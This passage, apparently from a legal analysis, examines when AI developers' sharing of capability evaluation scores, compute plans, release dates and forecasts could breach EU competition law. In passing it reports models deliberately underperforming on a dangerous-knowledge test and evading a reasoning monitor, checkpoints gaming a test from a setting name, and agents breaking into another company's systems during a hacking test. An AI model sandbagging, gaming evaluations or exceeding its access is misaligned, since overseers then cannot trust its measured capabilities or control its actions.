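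Developers probably fear the leak in the second row most, but it is difficult to treat as an infringement. A concerted practice needs at least two participants, and A did not take part. B may have acted badly by listening, but it has not coordinated with A. A would have better claims against the evaluator for breach of contract, and perhaps against both the evaluator and B for misuse of trade secrets. The position changes if the evaluator also tells a third developer, C, and B and C each know that the other has heard. B and C could then coordinate their launches around A's, as the travel agencies in *Eturas* could by tacitly accepting the same cap.

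In the fourth row, A's own experience counts against it. If an evaluator tells A's head of safety over lunch that B's model is "further along than yours", A learns something about B, and also that the evaluator reveals information about one developer to another. An authority could argue that each time A gave the evaluator a result after that, it accepted the risk that the result would be passed on. A should object at once, and probably withhold its results until the evaluator has dealt with the problem.

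Evaluators' confidentiality rules are therefore also useful evidence for developers. METR (2026) assigns information to six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, including its capabilities, its developer and the timing of the evaluation, and they refer to the model by a codename. A developer that chose an evaluator with such rules, and had no sign that anyone was ignoring them, could credibly say that it did not foresee a leak. The rules are less effective if the same people move from one developer to the next, because they remember what they saw.

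An evaluator might also advise B, without naming anyone, to test for multi-day intrusions before its next launch because models have started to manage them. This case lies between the first two rows. B learns little about any one company if the evaluator has recently worked at ten, but if B knows that the evaluator has worked only at A, B can guess whose model is meant and look up what A's safety framework requires. A court would have to decide whether the guess was precise enough, and whether A had expressly or tacitly consented to the advice. The evaluator could lower the risk by giving the same advice to every developer or by publishing it.

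If the evaluator publishes the result, competitors and customers learn it at the same time, so nobody has a private advantage. But a developer's right to redact does little to prevent signalling. Anthropic's redactions were meant to keep useful know-how from rivals, not to keep them uncertain about its plans. Removing a valuable training technique may conceal nothing about the next launch. A developer that wanted its rivals to read a sentence such as "the company intends to hold this model back until June" would have no reason to remove it, since it contains no know-how. The risk is smaller if the evaluator decides for itself what to write and leaves out launch plans that readers don't need in order to understand the danger.

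## When a dangerous-capability result reveals a product roadmap

The sensitivity of a test result depends on what a rival can work out from it, whether the rival receives it directly or through an evaluator. An evaluation report contains several kinds of information, and a developer can share some without the others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, has examples of most of them. Anyone may discuss the card now, but a month earlier some parts would have been far more useful to a competitor than others.

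### What a rival learns from each part

The test method is usually the safest part to share. One test in the card has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, and the model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A rival could copy this design without learning how well any OpenAI model did.

Still, a method can disclose more than its author intends. OpenAI dropped two older hacking tests because they had become too easy, so privately asking a rival for "something harder" would have hinted at an unreleased model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for a later model, lists separate biology tests for the "High" and "Critical" capability levels, so a test's name may reveal which level the developer is worried about. Another test in the Astra card measures how well a model writes low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware. If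 that hardware had still been secret, describing the test would have disclosed part of a compute plan.

The score shows how capable the model is and, compared with an older score, how much it has improved. In a test of breaking into software similar to that in OpenAI's internal systems, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on one. Some results also indicate costs. With four attempts at each problem, Astra solved 99.2% of a set of reverse-engineering problems, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as many output tokens (the units of text that a model produces). A rival that learned this before the launch could have guessed that OpenAI was able to charge less for the same work.

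The identity and date of the checkpoint can reveal when a model is likely to launch, even though they look like routine record-keeping. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, received launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A rival that knew SecureBio had just received launch candidates could have expected a launch within weeks, even without seeing any scores. But it would have needed to know this interval for several releases to predict a date with much confidence, and a bad result could still have delayed the launch.

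A score also depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out an ability. When OpenAI's experts tested whether Astra could break into a widely used web browser, they gave it web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that work on parts of a task), but no expert hints. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version without some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. A rival that knows the effort behind a score can judge how much higher it might go. A score of 60% after an afternoon of testing leaves more room for improvement than 60% after a month of specialist work. Without this information, the rival can only treat the score as a minimum. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound on what the model can do.

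Safeguard results reveal more directly what the future product will be like. SecureBio asked an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its separate biology filters switched off, for help evading the checks that companies run before making DNA to order. The model refused only 2.1% of the requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. A rival that heard about the first result would have known that OpenAI had something to fix before the launch. A developer also has most reason to test its full production safeguards shortly before a release, so news that such tests are under way suggests that a release is near.

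A developer's planned response to a dangerous-capability result can reveal its product plans directly. On 1 September, two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra would be available soon and that a small group of testers would get its advanced hacking abilities first. That announcement was public, but if OpenAI had told a competitor the same thing in a private call a few weeks earlier, the competitor would have learned the approximate release date and one of the main restrictions. It could then have used the intervening weeks to seek business from the security companies that would have to wait for those abilities.

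### From the score to the release

A rival that learns a developer's dangerous-capability score can predict whether the developer will go ahead with a release as planned, delay it, restrict it or cancel it. The rival compares the score with the developer's capability threshold, looks up the safeguards required above that threshold, and estimates how long they will take to put in place. The safeguard requirements are often public. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets them out for its High and Critical capability levels.

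Astra's last weeks before release are a well-documented example of the whole chain:

- *7 August 2026.* After a few days of tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.
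- *18 August.* OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training. The largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.
- *28 August.* The company restarted a large training run that it had paused.
- *1 September.* It concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level, and that its safeguards were good enough for release.
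- *3 September.* It released the model, with limited access to the advanced hacking abilities.

The result changed OpenAI's conduct within a day, and OpenAI acknowledged delaying parts of both development and release. But a rival that had heard the news privately on 6 August would have struggled to predict the release date. Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level, so no earlier case showed how long the safeguards would take, and a guess of three months would have been as reasonable as the actual four weeks. The rival might also have attributed the two-week pause in training to the result, when it followed a separate incident in which agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

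The statement of 18 August also shows how easily a safety update can reveal information about capacity and cost. Besides the training run on hold, OpenAI disclosed that monitoring its models took roughly 20% as much computing power as the computing being monitored.

GPT-6.2 Astra was again at the Critical level for hacking. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), it also reached the High level for AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), which GPT-6 Astra had not. OpenAI launched the model despite both results. A threshold probably affects the timetable most when a developer's model crosses it before the required safeguards exist.

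People also have to use judgment between the score and the release. OpenAI defines the Critical level for hacking in words. A model can reach it, for example, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. The numbers in OpenAI's system card are only "indicative" thresholds. In biology, Astra exceeded them on three of the four tests for the High level, two of which may have become too easy. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. According to OpenAI's framework update, an internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, more tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

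The published rules change too. In March 2025, Anthropic added one capability threshold and split another in two. A later 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, but a substantially revised version took effect in February 2026. A rival that relied on an old text could easily make a wrong prediction. OpenAI also has a second policy for models that fall under the EU AI Act, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

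Some policies take account of what competitors do. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in Fortune (2025), says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A clause like OpenAI's makes a private test result more useful to a rival. If the rival knows that a model is waiting for safeguards, it can consider whether launching its own model without them would lead the other company to relax its requirements. *Banco BPN* also covers inferences of this kind, about how a firm would react to a competitor's move.

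### An invented example: 68 against a threshold of 70

The companies and figures in this example are invented. Developer A tests its checkpoints for the ability to help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Under its published framework, A cannot release a model that scores above 70 points until extra safeguards are in place. A's head of safety tells a counterpart at Developer B that the latest checkpoint scored 68, up from 55 six weeks earlier.

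The score has risen by 13 points in six weeks, or just over 2 points a week. At that rate the model will cross the threshold in about a week, and B can expect A to start its safeguard process by then. If A's last two models each spent about four weeks in that process, B can expect the launch in roughly five weeks.

A could instead stop training and release the present checkpoint immediately, because 68 is still below 70. B can therefore predict either a launch within days or none for about five weeks. B still learns a lot if it previously thought that A might launch at any time in the next six months. B may also be able to judge which is more likely. If A's framework requires safeguards for any model close to the threshold, as Anthropic's 2025 wording suggested, an immediate launch is unlikely.

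Knowing this, B can launch within the month if its own model is ready, and sign up customers who might otherwise have chosen A. If its model isn't ready, B can cancel a price cut it had planned because it feared A's launch. B can also advertise to legitimate biologists, expecting A's new safeguards to hinder their work.

Under the test in *Banco BPN*, the score is confidential and probably strategic. It describes the present, so the outcome depends on what B can infer by combining it with A's framework and earlier launches. Murray calls this a "reality test". The earlier score of 55 matters as much as the 68 because without it, B would know that A was close to the threshold, but not whether A would cross it in a week or had been stuck there since spring.

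The call would be much harder to defend if the two companies had also agreed how to respond to such scores. Felstead discusses a scheme in which developers notify each other when a model fails a safety threshold and then all pause (*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, 2026). Felstead thinks this could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but that US courts could readily treat it as a restriction of output. In the EU, the wording of Article 101 on technical development would create the same difficulty.

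### Changing one fact at a time

The table ranks the original call and five variants from most to least risky. Everything else about the example stays the same. The ranking is an inference from *Banco BPN*, not decided law.

| What B receives | Confidential? | Strategic? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores of 68 and 55 for an unreleased model | Yes | Probably | High |
| Only "below the threshold" | Yes | Possibly, because B learns that A is free to launch | Medium to high |
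| A result pooled across developers | Yes | Only if B can guess which developer it concerns | Medium, or low in a large group |
| The two scores for a model already on sale | Often | Usually not, except for what they suggest about the next model | Fairly low |
| The two scores, after A has published them | No | Yes, but B learns nothing new | Low |
| Only the test method | Perhaps | No | Very low |

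If A reports only "below the threshold", without a score, B can no longer calculate when A will cross it. But B still learns that A has a model worth testing and that this particular risk does not stand in the way of a launch. If A sends the same message every month, B will notice the month when it doesn't arrive. The message is also nearly useless as a warning, because A would send it whether the model scored 20 or 69.

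Pooling works better for safety. Suppose eight developers send their results to a consultant, who reports only that one of them is within five points of its threshold. B has a reason to test its own model again but can't tell which of the other seven is close. The protection fails if everyone knows that only A is about to release a model. An average score would be harder to trace but not very informative, because the developers may use different tests and thresholds.

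Once the model is on sale, A has already made the decision that B would most like to predict. The scores may still be confidential, since B can't test the model with its safeguards removed. The remaining risk is what B could learn about the next model. B could see how fast A is improving from the rise of 13 points in six weeks, and the score of 68 suggests that the successor will cross the threshold. A could reduce this risk by leaving out the earlier score of 55. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models when they evaluated each other's systems in 2025, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason.

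If A publishes first, the scores are no longer confidential, and A's customers can use them too. In cases about effects, the European Union considers an exchange less likely to restrict competition if it adds little to market transparency, and repeating a published figure adds almost nothing. Under the reasoning of *Banco BPN*, however, publishing the scores on Friday wouldn't excuse A for telling B about them on Monday. A would also have to avoid using the publication to signal to its rivals.

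Sharing the method carries the least risk because it contains nothing about A's model, and both *Banco BPN* and paragraph 386 of the Horizontal Guidelines leave room for sharing general methods. A should explain the test without adding advice such as "run this before your next launch", because B would wonder what A had found.

### Whether a score is precise enough

A's lawyers would probably concentrate on the words "sufficient precision", because the calculation in the example treats two scores as reliable measurements. If the test has 100 questions and the model answers each of them once, chance alone could shift the 68 by up to about nine points either way, and the true improvement could be anything from nothing to 26 points. The model might never reach 70 if it isn't improving, or it might get there in about three days if it is gaining 26 points every six weeks. It may also have passed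 70 already. A could narrow these ranges by repeating the test, but B wouldn't know whether A had done so.

Real results have larger distortions. On one of OpenAI's tests of practical laboratory knowledge, which had an indicative threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63% if refusals to answer counted as failures and 90% if they counted as successes. On a test of predicting which altered virus shells would package successfully, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529. A rival that extrapolated from those two scores would have predicted that OpenAI's models would never cross the threshold.

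A high score can also mislead. Astra got 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but in one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw and succeeded with a different one it remembered. On a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, some checkpoints inferred the number of correct answers from the name of a software setting.

Models can also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. B therefore can't be sure that a model that scored 68 can't do better.

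Different tests may give conflicting results. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra was about three percentage points better than GPT-6 Astra on one virology test but worse on two other biology tests. A rival that heard only one of these results would have got a false impression of the new model.

This argument is convincing for a bare score on a single test. For many biology scores, an authority probably could not explain every step from the score to a product launch.

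The argument is much weaker when the sender explains what the score means. When A's head of safety says "we'll cross next week", she has already allowed for how noisy the test is, how often the model refused and how hard the evaluators tried. OpenAI likewise drew on several tests and expert opinion when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused work because of that conclusion. A conclusion of this kind is usually more sensitive than the scores behind it, because it is more useful for predicting a launch. Researchers who remove the numbers from a message but leave in the conclusion may therefore still be disclosing the more sensitive information.

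B also doesn't need an exact date. If it is deciding whether to spend heavily on an early launch, "probably not in the next month" may be all it needs to know. Rivals should remain uncertain about each other's timing, so a court could well find a rough estimate precise enough.

Developer A can warn developer B about a dangerous capability without giving B all the details that would make A's launch predictable. To check its own model, B needs to know which ability to look for, how to test for it, and perhaps how much effort A needed to find it. A can leave out the date of the checkpoint, the earlier score and its planned response, which are the details that make the launch predictable. Even without them, B will know that the warning came from A and will suspect that the finding comes from a new model.

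## Compute plans and release dates, shared privately or announced

Compute plans and release dates are the plainest cases of commercially sensitive information that AI developers might share. A rival that is told the release date doesn't need to predict the launch. It can also predict a launch from a compute plan, mostly by doing a division, whereas predicting one from a virology score requires several uncertain guesses.

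### Chips as production capacity

The General Court has treated exchanges about production capacity as restrictions by object, although the firms in those cases also discussed prices. An AI developer needs capacity to serve customers and to train new models.

The chips that serve customers are production capacity in the ordinary sense. Every answer takes computing time, so the number of chips limits how many answers the company can sell in a day. If developer A tells its rival B that it will be short of these chips until June, B learns that until then A can't take on many large customers and so has little reason to cut its prices.

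Training chips are more like a research laboratory, because they limit how soon a developer can have a new model and how quickly it can respond to competitors. If developer A has committed all its training chips to one run until August, developer B can launch in May without fearing that A will respond with a new large model in June.

### From a compute plan to a date

Anyone who knows four numbers can calculate how long a training run will take:

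Training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Total operations is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Peak speed is the most operations one chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

Suppose A plans a run of 2×10^27 operations on 200,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5×10^15 operations per second, and expects 40% utilisation. (All these figures are invented.) Together the chips perform 200,000 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.4 = 2×10^20 operations per second. The run takes 2×10^27 ÷ 2×10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If it starts on 1 March, it ends around 25 June.

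A can't sell the model on 25 June, because the calculation covers only pretraining, the long first phase. A must then turn the raw model into a usable product (post-training) and finish its safety tests. B can look up how long these steps took for earlier models. If A's last three models came out 70 to 90 days after pretraining ended, B can expect the launch between 3 and 23 September. A hardware failure or an alarming test result could still upset the schedule, but B has a three-week window half a year in advance, even though nobody has mentioned a launch.

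### What outsiders can already estimate

Some of these inputs are not secret. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, estimates how many operations were used to train published models, and uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the size of large data centres. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, a 400-megawatt site can power roughly 200,000 chips.

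| Input | What outsiders can find out | What A's private figure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | The chip maker normally publishes it. | Very little, unless A designed the chip itself |
| Number of chips | They can estimate the total at a site. | How many of them this run will use |
| Utilisation | Developers have published some past figures. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model. | A modest correction |
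| Total operations | They can estimate it for earlier models and extrapolate. | The size of a model that doesn't exist yet |
| Start date | Usually nothing | The day from which B can start counting |

An outsider might guess that the run needs 1×10^27 to 4×10^27 operations, at a utilisation of 30% to 50%. With 200,000 chips, it could take from 46 to 309 days. If A discloses the number of operations, the range shrinks to 93 to 154 days, and if A also discloses the start date, B can estimate when the run will end. The size and start date of the run are therefore much more sensitive than the make of the chips.

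A also can't assume that a figure is public because a specialist could work it out. The European Union does not regard information as readily available if the cost of collecting it deters other firms. A developer that confirms Epoch AI's estimate to a rival also gives the rival new information, because the rival learns that the estimate is accurate.

### When the chip supplier is also a rival

Some developers have an ordinary commercial reason to disclose compute plans to a competitor. Anthropic, for instance, rents chips from Google, which develops the competing Gemini models. If Anthropic wants 100,000 chips in March, it has to tell Google so that Google can reserve them.

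The European Union notes that specific rules apply when a supplier and its customer also compete with each other downstream. More generally, firms that cooperate lawfully may exchange information if the cooperation objectively requires it and they share no more than they need. Google's cloud staff need to know how many chips to provide, of what type, where and when, but not the size of the next Claude model or its launch date.

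Because Google is a single undertaking, the law on information exchange does not stop its cloud staff from talking to its model developers. Anthropic therefore has a good reason to ask for a contractual barrier between the two groups.

### Release dates

Under *HSBC*, rivals must remain uncertain about the timing, extent and details of a firm's next move, and an internal launch schedule can reveal all three.

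If A tells B that its next model will come out on 14 October, B can plan its own launch and prices around that date. B could also do this after hearing A's test scores, but it would need to do some calculation first. Hearing that A will release nothing before the new year would be just as useful to B, because it could then go through December without offering a discount.

Confirming a rumour in private is risky because it gives a competitor a fact that other companies on the market lack. For example, newspapers often report that a model is coming "within weeks", and A's head of safety may see no harm in telling a counterpart at B that the report is right.

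A release date stops being sensitive once the model is out, but a compute plan can stay sensitive for much longer. If a company orders chips for delivery over three years, a rival can still use the order to help predict the company's capacity in the third year, even if the order is old by then.

### What safety requires

One safety reason to share compute data is to check that developers have really paused. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), a pause is effective only if the leading developers take part together and can verify each other's compliance. Whether they may lawfully agree to pause is a separate question. If the agreement is unlawful, verification makes matters worse, because the EU regards monitoring deviations as one way that information exchange supports collusion.

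An inspector needs a lot of detail to verify a limit. In the example above, A's chips perform about 1.7×10^25 operations a day. If the participants had banned any run above 10^26 operations, A could break the limit in six days, so an inspector would have to look every few days or read logs that A can't alter. But B only needs to hear from the inspector that A stayed below the limit in June, not how many chips A has ordered or when A hopes to resume.

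Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes relying on evaluators with employee-like access, whom he describes as the key to verifying any commitment on pace. This arrangement keeps the raw data away from rivals, provided the evaluators don't pass it on.

Developers might also share release dates to stagger risky releases. If two models with new hacking abilities came out in the same week, security companies would have to prepare for both at once, and outside testers would have to divide their staff. The developers could avoid this without exchanging dates if each gave its date to a public agency, which could ask one of them to wait. The agency would still have to be careful about the reasons it gave. If there were only three developers, A, B and C, and it told B that a week was taken, B could infer that A or C was about to launch. The agency would reveal less if it also turned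 down some weeks because its own testers were busy.

Governments can also change release dates without any contact or coordination between rivals. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials examined its capabilities. Developers that joined a voluntary calendar of release dates would still be responsible for what they learned about each other, because the European Union exempts exchanges that the law requires but not those that public authorities merely encourage.

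### Announcements that customers can use

A developer can usually avoid the problem by announcing its plans publicly, but the European Union insists that Article 101 can also apply to websites, press releases, conference speeches and investor calls. For instance, if everybody knows that an input is getting more expensive, companies may mention the rising cost in public, but they must not reveal how they intend to respond. An AI developer could likewise complain about chip prices, but it would take a risk by adding that it will postpone its next training run until they fall.

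The European Union accepts that announcements about future capacity or prices can help customers decide what to buy. It is more suspicious when the plans may never be carried out or the supplier makes no commitment to its customers.

That distinction comes from the European Commission's *Case AT.39850 Container Shipping* (2016). Container shipping companies used to announce "general rate increases" on their websites and in the press. According to Pinsent Masons' *European Commission accepts price transparency commitments by container liner shipping companies*, they usually did so three to five weeks in advance, gave the expected increase but not the final price, and could change it at any time. These announcements were of little use to customers but more useful to competitors. One company could announce an increase, wait to see whether the others announced something similar, and withdraw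 it if they didn't, without losing a customer.

Fourteen carriers offered to change how they announced prices, and the European Commission made their commitments binding. FreightWaves' *European Commission adopts decision in price signaling case* (2016) reported that, from 7 December 2016, the carriers would stop announcing price increases without the full price and would be bound by the prices they published. The commitments of one carrier, Hamburg Süd, did not cover general financial information.

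The container shipping case, like *Insurance Ireland*, ended without a finding that anyone broke the law (European Commission, 2016), so it is a weak precedent. Monckton Chambers' *Commission accepts commitments regarding container freight announcements* (2016) describes the Commission's theory as a significant departure from *Wood Pulp*, where the Court of Justice held that quarterly price announcements to customers were not in themselves an infringement. No court has had to choose between the two approaches in a case about container prices, because the carriers settled with the Commission.

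By these standards, an AI developer can safely announce "our new model will be available on 14 October at this price, and you can order it now". Customers can act on it, and the company would annoy them if it changed its mind. "We expect to double our capacity next year" is harder to judge. It may reassure a bank that wants to build its customer service on the model, particularly if the developer will guarantee an amount of capacity in the contract. Without that guarantee, the statement may be more useful to rivals than to the bank.

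### Tyre makers and earnings calls

Listed companies regularly discuss their results and plans with investors on earnings calls, which anyone can follow. According to Luther's *No ‘Carte blanche’ for dawn raids under EU Antitrust Law* (2025), the Commission suspected that tyre manufacturers had used public communications to signal price increases to each other. It carried out surprise inspections in early 2024, and Michelin challenged the decision ordering the inspection of its premises.

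The General Court accepted in *Michelin v Commission* (T-188/24, 9 July 2025) that statements on earnings calls can be "sufficiently serious indicia" to justify an inspection, according to Ashurst's *General Court*. But Michelin won in part. European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025) reports that the Commission had too little evidence for the period before 16 January 2019, so it can't use documents from that period. Michelin did not intend to appeal (European Rubber Journal's *Michelin welcomes EU court ruling in antitrust case* (2025)).

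The judgment concerns only whether the Commission had enough reason to look for evidence. It does not establish that any tyre maker signalled anything, or that a remark to investors can infringe Article 101 by itself. It does show how the Commission finds its cases. The Commission had screened "hundreds of thousands" of earnings calls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Judgment Reveals the Extent of European Commission Market Surveillance*. The law firm also warns that a company can be at risk even if financial disclosure laws require its public statements.

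According to the European Union, a director in the Commission's competition department said in January 2026 that the department was investigating exchanges of information through public channels, such as earnings calls and press releases that reveal commercial strategy. The Commission has not named AI developers as a target.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft routinely tell investors how much they expect to spend on data centres and equipment, which in effect announces their future capacity. Investors need the total to judge whether the company can afford it, but they seldom need the start date of a particular training run. If a chief financial officer added that the company would gladly spend less if its competitors did, that remark would mainly interest those competitors.

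### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in an essay that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No incident had prompted it. Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to Gangwar (2026), *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

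The announcement reduced rivals' uncertainty. A competitor that had expected the model in early July could move its estimate to mid-August or later. But it couldn't calculate a date as in the example above, because the passage gives neither the size of the run nor the number of chips. It also couldn't assume that Anthropic would release nothing in the meantime. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway.

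The announcement does not look good if judged by *Container Shipping* alone, because it commits Anthropic to nothing that a customer could rely on, and the words "at least" leave the end date open. However, it had other legitimate audiences. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that Anthropic had made its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier. Its new shareholders would want to know about a delay to its next main product. The essay also used Anthropic's conduct to argue for legislation, which companies are free to do.

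Anthropic's strongest point is that its delay did not depend on anyone else. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the company's steps voluntary and unilateral, and the delay had already begun when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic could not recover the weeks it had already given up, whereas a shipping company could withdraw a price increase if nobody followed.

According to Gangwar, Anthropic also wants other developers to slow down, which calls for care under competition law. Amodei describes using "market-like forces" to spread good practices, for instance by asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic. This is competition for staff and is fairly safe, as is a demand that the law make every developer wait. It would have been riskier to suggest a timetable to competitors, with a sentence such as "we hope our competitors will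 spend the winter the same way". As it stands, the announcement probably does not infringe Article 101.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic had made a riskier statement in June 2026, when its in-house institute wrote, in an essay quoted by Felstead, that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". This fits both of the European Union's descriptions of signalling, which are telling competitors what a firm would like them to do and telling them how it will react to their conduct.

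A developer's promise to slow down if a rival does too can work without any agreement. Developer B may want to slow down but fear that developer A will overtake it. Once A has made this promise, B has less to fear. If B then makes the same promise, both can train more slowly without speaking to each other. Safety researchers like conditional promises because they might end a race in this way, and a competition authority would be wary of them for the same reason. It would easily recognise the pattern if two airlines each announced that they would raise fares if the other did.

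In Anthropic's defence, the June statement was tentative, gave no date, and depended on verification systems that did not yet exist. Felstead, writing only about US law, thinks a pause each developer chooses for itself raises little concern. But the commitments, notification duties and checks that would make a joint pause effective would also help to prove an agreement.

The wording of a public promise therefore matters a great deal. The assessments in the table are inferences, and the statements are invented.

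| Public statement | What makes the speaker slow down | Probable risk |
|---|---|---|
| "We won't start a larger run until our security meets this standard." | Its own rule | Low |
| "We will wait 60 days after each new model if the law requires it of everyone." | A law | Low |
| "We will slow down if our competitors do." | Rivals' conduct | Considerable, especially if a rival accepts |
| "We are holding our model until March, and nobody needs to launch before then." | Its own decision, with a hint to rivals | High |

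OpenAI has made a promise of the first type. According to Constantin (2026, *Sam Altman*), chief executive Sam Altman announced that the company now writes explicit safety cases before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly. The rule may slow OpenAI down, but it contains no date and applies regardless of what Anthropic does.

The exchange of public statements in September 2026 is harder to classify. Amodei's essay distinguished Anthropic's unilateral commitment to admit evaluators from industry-wide limits on the rate of progress, some of which he called "legally challenging". *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman endorsed the essay and promised to give evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed agreement with the essay the day it appeared, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit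 claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In their complaint, quoted by Stan, the subscribers who sued the companies in California allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

An EU authority could put the same theory to the companies under Article 101, but in September they had accepted little that was definite. Access for evaluators did not set a release date, and nobody had put a number on "pace". Anthropic's six-week delay in November was more definite, so a claimant might present it as the first result of the September statements. Anthropic could reply that nobody else is known to have promised six weeks, and that it had its own reasons. OpenAI's earlier pause in training also had a separate cause, the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety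 slowdown* (2026). Under *Wood Pulp*, parallel delays would prove coordination only if there were no other plausible explanation.

A developer can publicly reject a public invitation. Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, did so within a week. It and others accused their American rivals of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance, according to *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026). Mistral presumably didn't have *Eturas* in mind, but it distanced itself from the invitation about as clearly as a company can.

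## Capability forecasts, private and required by regulation

Even before scheduling its next launch, a developer usually has an estimate of when its models will reach a given level of ability. How sensitive such a forecast is depends mainly on whose models it covers and what evidence supports it. The question is more pressing under EU regulation because developers of the most advanced models are expected to write these forecasts down and may use estimates made jointly with competitors.

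### A developer's forecast of its own models

Suppose developer A tells its rival B that one of A's models will probably be able to carry out a complete network intrusion by June. A bases this forecast on its knowledge of when its next training run starts, how many chips the run will use and how quickly recent checkpoints improved. A can also change the date by ordering more chips. A is largely predicting its own conduct, whereas the makers of television tubes who exchanged demand forecasts were predicting what their customers would do.

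Under *Banco BPN*, such a forecast is confidential and probably strategic if it is at all precise. An 80% chance between April and June is close to a launch window. If A instead gives a 10% chance by March, 50% by September and 90% by the end of the following year, B still has to prepare for a launch at almost any time over nearly two years. A forecast that nothing will happen can be just as useful to B. If B learns that A doesn't expect to reach this level before 2029, it could postpone an expensive project of its own.

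A can argue that the forecast concerns what a model will be able to do, and that A might keep the model for internal use or block the function before selling it. A would not have this argument if it had disclosed a release date.

### A forecast for the whole field

A developer can also forecast when any company's model will reach the level. Such a forecast looks like information about the state of an industry, which the Horizontal Guidelines generally treat as harmless. If the forecast is based only on public evidence, a developer can discuss it with a competitor at little risk, along with related questions such as how quickly algorithms are improving or whether training data will run short.

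However, the author may have used private data as well, and a competitor can sometimes work out roughly what that data showed. Let q be the chance that at least one other company reaches the level by June, and p the chance that A does. If the two are independent, the chance F that somebody reaches it is:

F = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)

Suppose A gives F as 70%, and B estimates from public evidence that q is about 30%. Then 1 − p is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, so B can infer that A puts p, the chance for its own models, at about 57%.

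This inference is rough, because A may have a higher opinion of the other companies than B does, and the chances aren't independent when all the developers use similar methods. But if A's forecasts matched the published ones for a year and then jumped from 30% to 70% in a week without any public news, B would suspect that A had seen a striking test result.

The risk is greatest when A leads the field. The first model to reach the level will then probably be A's, so A's forecast for the field is nearly the same as its forecast for itself. A company two years behind the leaders reveals much less about its own models when it publishes a forecast for the field.

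Even a general remark such as "progress will continue because longer training still helps" is a disclosure if A could know it only from an unpublished run. A could avoid the problem by assigning the forecast to employees who see only public information. But the forecast would then be less useful to safety researchers, who often want a developer's forecast because it draws on private evidence.

### An outside group's forecast

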